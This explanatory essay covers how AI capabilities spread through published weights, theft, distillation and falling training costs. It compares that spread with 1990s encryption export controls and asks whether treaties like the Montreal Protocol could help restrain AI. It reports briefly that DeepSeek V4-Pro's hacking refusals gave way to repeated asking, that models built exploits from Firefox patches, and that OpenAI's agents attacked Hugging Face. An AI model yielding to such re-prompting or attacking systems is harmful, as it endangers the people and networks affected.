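A capability spreads most quickly when the developer publishes the model's weights. This has advantages, such as letting a hospital run the model without sending patients' data to anyone. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can't undo it. When AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but asking again a few times overcame the refusals.

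Theft has the same effect if the thief posts the weights online. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A state that stole a model would more likely keep the theft secret, so outsiders might not know the capability had spread. A 2024 RAND report listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and concluded that nobody could yet reliably protect them from the most capable states.

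A rival can also copy much of what a model does without touching its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers weak evidence that it can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold. About 4 billion tokens of output were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling its Claude models, may have collected 100 billion.

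A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is small. On problems from an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, a copy with 32 billion weights scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Developers can slow distillation by offering their best models only to selected customers.

Methods spread through publications and through employees who change jobs or gossip. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. Just knowing that something works helps a rival decide where to focus its effort. But the rival still has to train a model, and Epoch AI notes that the leaders keep improving in the meantime.

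### What falling costs do

Even if nobody leaked or published anything, a capability would spread as training got cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

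"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders get further than before. Leading developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach the same level later, when the leaders have moved on.

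The formula for the delay from chip controls also works for budgets. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, an actor with one hundredth of the leader's budget can match the leader's current model after

ln 100 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

| Budget compared with the leader's | Delay if compute needed falls sixfold a year | Delay if it falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
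| 1/100 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 1/10,000 | 5.1 years | 8.4 years |

If the leader spent $1 billion on a training run, the last row describes someone with $100,000, which a small criminal group could afford.

After those 2.6 years, the leader can buy a hundred times as much effective training even if its budget hasn't grown, so the smaller developer is still a hundredfold behind. That gap may protect people if the leader's better model can block attacks by the weaker one, but it offers little protection if the weaker model can already help somebody make a weapon.

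The 2.6-year estimate leaves out several factors. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and including this shortens the estimate to 2.2 years. It would be shorter still if the smaller developer's budget grew, and longer if leaders kept their best algorithms secret or the follower lacked skilled people or good data. Some dangerous models may never need a large budget. AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

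People also need hardware to run a model, and those requirements are falling too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer matched frontier models within a year. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that rules aimed at heavy users of compute are poorly suited to models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

The formula's biggest omission is that some people may be able to download a model instead of training their own, so they wouldn't have to wait for training to get cheaper.

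### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so any single figure depends partly on when you measure it.

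Epoch AI has calculated an average lag using its own index. Hacking ability matters more for containment than general ability does, and AISI has measured it separately, as have Lee and Barry (2026) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | What was compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3 months |
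| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before the public could download Kimi's weights.

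The estimated lag also depends on the test. The low end of AISI's July range, four months, comes from 70 short tasks. The high end, seven months, comes from longer exercises, such as a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the longer exercises less because it has fewer of them. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models for tests they can see, so the private figure may be more accurate.

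Still, even 10 months is shorter than the delay we would expect from the cost route alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. At the sixfold rate, a tenfold gap should mean a delay of about 15 months, but GLM-5.3 was only 6 or 7 months behind on hacking. Distillation and copied methods probably explain part of the difference, although a company's total spending is only a rough guide to the size of its largest training run.

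The copy can also be cheaper to use. AISI estimates that one attempt at a simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The closest precedent for controlling something this easy to copy is the American attempt to stop exports of strong encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, so a longer key is safer. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about a trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number.

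The US government classed encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In the early 1990s software companies could get quick approval for 40-bit keys, which the National Security Agency (NSA) could presumably break. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

Published code undermined US export controls on encryption almost at once. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread around the world. Customs officials investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules also exempted printed books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. PGP's publishers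 used this exemption to sell its source code as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, which cast doubt on whether the government could require a licence to publish it.

Meanwhile, foreign companies sold strong encryption that American companies couldn't export. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and at least 167 of them were strong. The ciphers American companies could export were also getting easier to break. In 1995 a French researcher needed eight days to find a 40-bit key, and in 1997 a student at Berkeley needed three and a half hours.

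The government gave way in stages. In late 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and began letting companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. In January 2000 it allowed exports of most consumer products with keys of any length after a single review, and required little more than a notification for published source code.

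The weak ciphers outlasted the rules by 15 years. Operators had set up their web servers to accept "export-grade" keys so that foreign browsers could connect, and many never turned this off. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection.
2. An attacker between them changes the request so that it asks for an export-grade key.
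3. The server sends a weak 512-bit key, and a bug makes the browser accept it.
4. The attacker works out the matching secret key, often in advance because many servers kept reusing the same one, and can then read the traffic. This took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.

About a quarter of the servers that researchers scanned would send such a key, including the NSA's public website. Two months later, a second attack, Logjam, exploited a similar leftover.

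For several years, the controls kept strong encryption out of the products most foreigners used by default, and the NSA probably read more messages as a result. But anyone determined to get strong encryption could get it, and most of the people left with the weak version weren't the ones the government was worried about.

AI is easier to control than encryption in at least one way. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but someone who wants a frontier model needs either the weights or an expensive training run. Withholding weights therefore delays others longer than withholding encryption code did.

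### Nonproliferation or resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should mostly give up on nonproliferation for AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that too many people know how to build capable models, and costs are falling too fast, for anyone to enforce limits worldwide without extreme measures. They also think nonproliferation makes society fragile. If only a few companies have a capability, nobody else gets much practice at defending against it, and a single leak catches everyone unprepared.

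They prefer resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harmful uses of a technology that has already spread. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into giving up a password. A model that helps write a persuasive email usually has no information about what the email is for, so training it to refuse won't achieve much. Email filters and browser warnings work better, and they work whether or not the criminal used AI.

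The essay also relies on a forecast that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Companies may well be slow, but an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. But Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

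Someone can accept that a capability will eventually spread and still support restrictions to delay it. Pilz and colleagues describe the time before malicious actors gain a newly discovered dangerous capability as a critical period for building defences. A delay helps more when defenders act quickly. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, and every two months the owners of half the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix. After a six-month delay, 12.5% of the computers are still vulnerable. If it takes a year for half the computers to be fixed, 71% are still vulnerable after the same delay.

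### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried this kind of delay in April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected partners so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. According to Anthropic, one of those partners, the developers of Firefox, fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025.

Other companies soon caught up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and AISI counted it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it improved the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the leading public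 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but behind them on a test of building attacks.

Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview is disputed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks it did. Lee and Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months suggests it may not have, since that long before August was the start of the year, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, had almost certainly reached that level. The public therefore waited between five and seven months to download a comparable model.

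Lambert first concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, because little seemed to change in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. But by then software developers had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and similar models to fix flaws. The quiet September could therefore mean either that the delay had been unnecessary or that it had worked. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by his view but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

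### The PHP patches

One of the October disclosures, PHP2Shell, concerned PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. People began to talk of a "Black October" because so many other critical flaws were disclosed around the same time. Lambert thinks more people and money then went into fixing software, and takes a report of strained emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working. By 30 October the chaos was confined to those running large digital products. That is a fairly good result for resilience, but Lambert was writing only about a week after the disclosures and expects the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

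Patching is also becoming harder to rely on. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects, then exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. This used to take expertise that few people had, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, it built working attacks from eight of them without human help.

Anyone can now do something similar with a downloaded model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 Firefox fixes that were visible in the public code but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Lambert explains that one of these attacks could let a website copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still need to get people to visit the site, but defenders may now have days to install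 a fix when they once had weeks.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

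Withholding the methods is a form of nonproliferation, but it serves resilience because defenders already have a replacement to switch to. The US government has published newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, that use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. The government, which held back stronger encryption in the 1990s, is now urging everyone to adopt it.

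The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. Two companies found them independently within months, so a third could too, and every other laboratory now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. The deadline, the end of June 2027, is just under seven months away, which is about as long as open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier on hacking. The comparison is rough. The lag is measured from a closed model's public release, and these models aren't public yet, so defenders have longer. But a foreign government or company may also have strong models that it hasn't released. Judging by the history of export-grade ciphers, many organisations will miss the deadline anyway.

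### Harms that resilience handles badly

Upgrading encryption can't protect a message that somebody has already recorded. The companies haven't said whether the weaknesses allow an attacker to decrypt old traffic. If they do, a spy agency could read everything it has stored. Medical records and the names of informants stay sensitive for decades.

Biological attacks are even harder to defend against, because people can't be patched like software. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Regulators authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but more than 1.5 million people had already died. A delay would still give governments time to prepare by screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks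 and improving ventilation. But these measures can limit an outbreak but can't undo one, so the case for keeping the capability scarce is much stronger than it is for phishing.

Some defences also cause harm. Protecting people from manipulative AI systems might require software that reads their private messages, and an automatic defence against hacking might need permission to act on sensitive networks without human approval.

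Resilience may fail completely against an AI system that nobody can control. A careful developer might see the danger and keep the model switched off, but falling costs would let others build one like it. Using more advanced AI as a defence wouldn't help if that AI had the same fault. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to restrict such models in advance, since nobody can reliably predict which capabilities defenders will be able to handle. The Next Web reports that the American government's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but not yet open ones. That gap is odd, because a developer can still withdraw a closed model after a bad result but can't recall an open one that others have copied.

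## What makes restraint last: penalties, substitutes and national interest

Inspecting data centres and delaying the release of dangerous models only help if governments want to keep the restrictions in place for years, even though each could gain something by cheating. Some restrictions have lasted. Factories have almost stopped making the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and most countries capable of building nuclear weapons haven't built any. But the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons from the start.

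### A game in which cheating pays

Suppose two rival states can each restrain a technology or race ahead with it. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each cell is what state A gets, the second is what state B gets, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 6 by restraining and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. The same is true for B, so each gains 2 by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Competing AI laboratories face a similar problem, but a government can impose a common rule on them. Nobody can impose one on two great powers, so the states have to change the payoffs instead.

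| Change | If the rival restrains: restrain or race | If the rival races: restrain or race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 8 | 0 or 2 | Race |
| Penalty of 6, with a 50% chance of being caught | 6 or 5 | 0 or −1 | Restrain |
| Payment of 3 for restraint | 9 or 8 | 3 or 2 | Restrain |
| Substitute worth 3 to a state that restrains | 9 or 8 | 3 or 2 | Restrain |
| Loss of trade worth 3 with a restrained rival | 6 or 5 | 0 or 2 | Copy the rival |
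| Each racer adds a 10% risk of a disaster that costs both states 30 | 6 or 5 | −3 or −4 | Restrain |

A penalty of 6 works here because inspectors catch half the cheats, so the expected penalty is 3. If the penalty is instead lost trade, a state that restrains can cut off one that races, but two racing states have no reason to cut each other off. Both restraining and both racing are then stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

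The last row matters most for AI. Each state that races lowers both states' payoffs by 3 (a 10% risk of losing 30), which outweighs the 2 it gains. If each racer added a 5% risk instead, its own expected loss would be 1.5, and both would race even though they would end up with −1 each instead of 6. A danger that threatens everyone therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, because each state counts only its own losses and its leaders have to believe that the danger is big enough.

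### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and destroy part of it. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the loss.

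The United States had an unusually strong interest in the treaty. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the country about $21 billion and eventually bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. By these estimates, the United States didn't face a prisoner's dilemma, because the benefits of cutting its own CFCs exceeded the costs whatever other countries did.

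Substitutes kept the cost of limiting CFCs low, though many weren't ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped working on some of them because CFCs were so cheap that nobody would buy anything else. Limits on CFCs created a market for the substitutes. DuPont accepted international limits in 1986, promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs, and began selling a new refrigerant a few years later. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the treaty.

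| | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries' use of CFCs | Half the 1986 level by 1998 | None from 2000 | None from 1996 |
| Poorer countries' use of CFCs | Ten years' delay | None from 2010 | None from 2010 |

The treaty allowed a few exceptions, such as asthma inhalers.

Negotiators also had to stop factories from moving to countries that hadn't joined. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and they restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. This made staying out expensive once the big markets had joined. To make sure those markets were included, the treaty took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC use. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992.

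China and India wanted help with the cost, and in 1990 the richer countries agreed to set up a fund that would pay poorer members for switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, a small sum compared with the benefits to the donors. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

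There was one serious violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal substitute, which China was phasing out because it also harmed ozone. Factories started to cheat when that substitute became scarcer and more expensive.

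In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located all of the rest. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions were back to roughly their level of 2008 to 2012. It took six years to discover the violation and only about one more to reverse most of it. The violators were small companies that Beijing had no strategic reason to protect. Getting a government to shut down its own secret AI project would be much harder.

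### Does the nuclear treaty deserve the credit?

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, with help from other members, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. The nuclear powers have kept that promise poorly. But each country also benefits from its neighbours' promises, because a state has less need of a bomb if it knows its rivals have none.

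Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and few members have built a bomb. That doesn't prove the treaty works, because the countries that joined may be the ones that didn't want nuclear weapons anyway, which statisticians call a selection problem. If 80 out of 100 countries don't want nuclear weapons and only those 80 join, members will have a perfect record even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour.

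Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for it in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each country's willingness to make such commitments from its record of joining other treaties. They then compared countries that had ratified the nuclear treaty with otherwise similar ones that hadn't. The countries that had ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

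The study is good evidence that members' low rate of weapons programmes isn't only a matter of who joined, but it can't fully separate the treaty's effect from the decision to join. A government may ratify just as it privately gives up on a bomb, and the treaty will then seem to have caused a decision its leaders had already made. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and ratified in 1975, while the United States and Canada were threatening to withhold nuclear technology and finance. Anyone who credits the treaty with South Korea's restraint has to explain how much it added to those threats.

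American protection also substitutes for a bomb. Japan and Germany could build one but rely on American nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and their restraint may weaken if they stop trusting the United States to protect them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, which Russia broke in 2014.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that the threat of American sanctions worked mostly by discouraging countries that depended on the United States from starting a nuclear weapons programme. The best-known cases, such as North Korea, are those where the threat had already failed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite heavy sanctions.

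Even rivals can support this kind of restraint when it applies to a third country. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China both said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). But the treaty lets its five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it shows little about how to get the two leading states to limit themselves.

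### The gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to keep him from infecting his children, so the girls were exposed to the risk of editing errors for very little benefit. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year.

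Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. He left prison in 2022. China had relied on guidelines that carried weak penalties, so in 2021 it made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

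Many other countries already had bans. Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. They found no country that explicitly allowed it.

The restraint appears to be holding in 2026. These three children are still the only publicly known births of this kind, though a clinic and a family could keep another one secret. Demand is also small, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. This substitute gives parents much of what they would want from editing, without the same risk of new mutations.

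Pressure to relax the bans is growing. In 2025 the American company Preventive said it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe, and three scientific and industry bodies responded to such interest by calling for a ten-year moratorium. If editing becomes safe and offers something that testing can't, such as protection against common diseases, people will fear it less and testing will be a weaker substitute.

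### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, describes dozens more cases of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and several space-based missile defences, and a treaty ended the kind of weather modification it had tried in Vietnam. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas suspects people overlook such cases because weapons that don't exist are less memorable than existing ones.

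AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds civilian examples of restraint, including geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its main example is nuclear power in the United States. In 1973 the government expected reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulation made new plants uneconomical, while the rest of the economy kept growing. AI Impacts uses this example to answer people who think only a global police state could stop AI for long.

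Many of these technologies may have been unattractive anyway, and Maas concedes that some looked unworkable or too expensive. A case is strong evidence only if someone wanted the technology and could probably have built it, but held back because of rules, pressure or fear. The ratings below are a rough judgement.

| Technology | Who wanted it? | Main reason for stopping | Evidence that restraint works |
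|---|---|---|---|
| Teller's giant bomb | Hardly anyone, since smaller ones were enough | Little military use | Weak |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | The US Air Force | Cost, radiation risk, and missiles that did the job | Weak |
| New American reactors | Power companies | High costs, partly due to regulation | Mixed |
| Vaccine trials by infection | Some researchers and volunteers | Medical ethics rules | Fairly strong |
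| South Korean bomb | The government | Threats from allies | Strong |

This leaves fewer cases than the lists suggest, but more than none.

The objection that restraint usually just delays a technology matters mainly to people who want a permanent ban. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years and that it has little evidence about pauses of 1,000 years. But 50 years would be a very long time for AI, and even five could be valuable if researchers used them to find out how to control advanced systems.

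It is less clear whether AI resembles these cases. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology took long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution owned the work, or when the public disliked it. Maas notes that these conditions are weaker or missing for AI. Companies already earn large revenues from each new model and can use them to train the next one.

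AI Impacts argues that innovation is easier to stop than copying, because it happens in a few places that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. It expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent leave the field. That would slow the fall in training costs, which otherwise undermines any limit on chips. It also doubts that policymakers would believe the promises made for powerful AI, since every new technology attracts hype. That argument has become much weaker, because by late 2026 leaders could see what AI was doing for mathematics and computer security without relying on forecasts.

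### Would great powers limit AI?

Koonin, the physicist who doubts that inspectors could verify an AI treaty, also argues that countries would be tempted to break one. He writes that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". He thinks climate agreements have disappointed because the costs come immediately and fall on particular industries, while the benefits come later and go partly to countries that did nothing. He expects AI agreements to fare worse, because a country that gave up the lead would lose military and intelligence advantages as well as money, and the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war.

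He also objects that restraint would be unpopular. Few citizens lost anything when their governments decided against nuclear weapons, but limits on AI might deprive people of better cancer diagnosis, cheaper food and faster growth. He doubts any government could resist patients, farmers and programmers for long. Many Americans dislike AI, but he thinks they object to how companies and police forces use it, not to their country being ahead.

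The self-interest argument fits the nuclear record better than the ozone record, which Koonin doesn't discuss. The Montreal Protocol lasted because its members made it cheap to comply and expensive to stay out. Those tools are weaker for AI. No fund could compensate the United States or China for giving up what each sees as the key to future power, and neither could easily punish the other without hurting itself.

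His argument about benefits seems overstated. A limit on training more powerful general models would leave existing ones in use, and developers could still build specialised systems for medicine or farming. People would lose future improvements, which they would miss less than something they already had. But the loss could be large, and the companies hoping to sell those improvements would lobby against the limit.

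The historian Niall Ferguson draws the opposite conclusion. In a companion paper that Koonin summarises, he uses the history of nuclear crises and arms control to argue that the races between companies and between superpowers are dangerous enough to justify a rapid US-China détente built on AI arms control. Mutual fear did lead the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missiles from 1972, though they agreed on very little else at the time.

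Ferguson's case is strongest if losing control of AI would harm every state, including the one that built it. Unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, which keeps a useful weapon, a country that builds an AI system it can't control may be the first victim. This is the shared-disaster row of the payoff table, where even a selfish state does better to hold back.

But the argument works only on leaders who believe the risk is high. With the numbers in that row, restraint is the better choice only when each racer adds a risk of more than about 7%, so a government that put it at 3% would race. A leader might also think the technology is dangerous but less so in his own country's hands, which is a reason to race harder. Koonin comes close to this view when he argues that the United States should stay ahead because its laboratories work under democratic oversight.

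The argument also leaves out AI systems that stay under human control. A system that hacks on command and stops when told endangers the other side but is useful to its owner. Rivals therefore have a better reason to agree that people should stay in control of AI than to agree on how capable it may become. And if researchers learned to control more powerful systems, the shared fear of losing control would fade and rivals would again be tempted to race.

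### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed mainly to commitments that require little of them. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, describes a week at the United Nations in September 2026. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

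Meanwhile, on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a hotline with China so that each country could notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the talks did not cover export controls on chips, which matter far more to who leads in AI. At their summit later that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up the hotline and hold a regular dialogue on AI.

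A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, for instance if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network and Beijing took it for an attack. It doesn't limit what anyone may build. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

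*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares an AI hotline with the centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 to exchange messages about nuclear arms. Those centres could rely on governments to know what their own missiles were doing. AI companies may be the only ones who know what their models have done, and some recent break-ins became public only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed therefore thinks a hotline is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. Otherwise, even a government that wanted to warn its rival promptly would depend on a company being willing to report its own mistake.

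When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This resembles the narrow agreements Koonin would accept, since neither country gains much from letting software start a war. But being "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list in a few seconds.

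At the same meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bloomberg quoted him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. He had previously argued that slowing down would help China catch up. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that new American restrictions on AI chips were also straining the truce between the United States and China.

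Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

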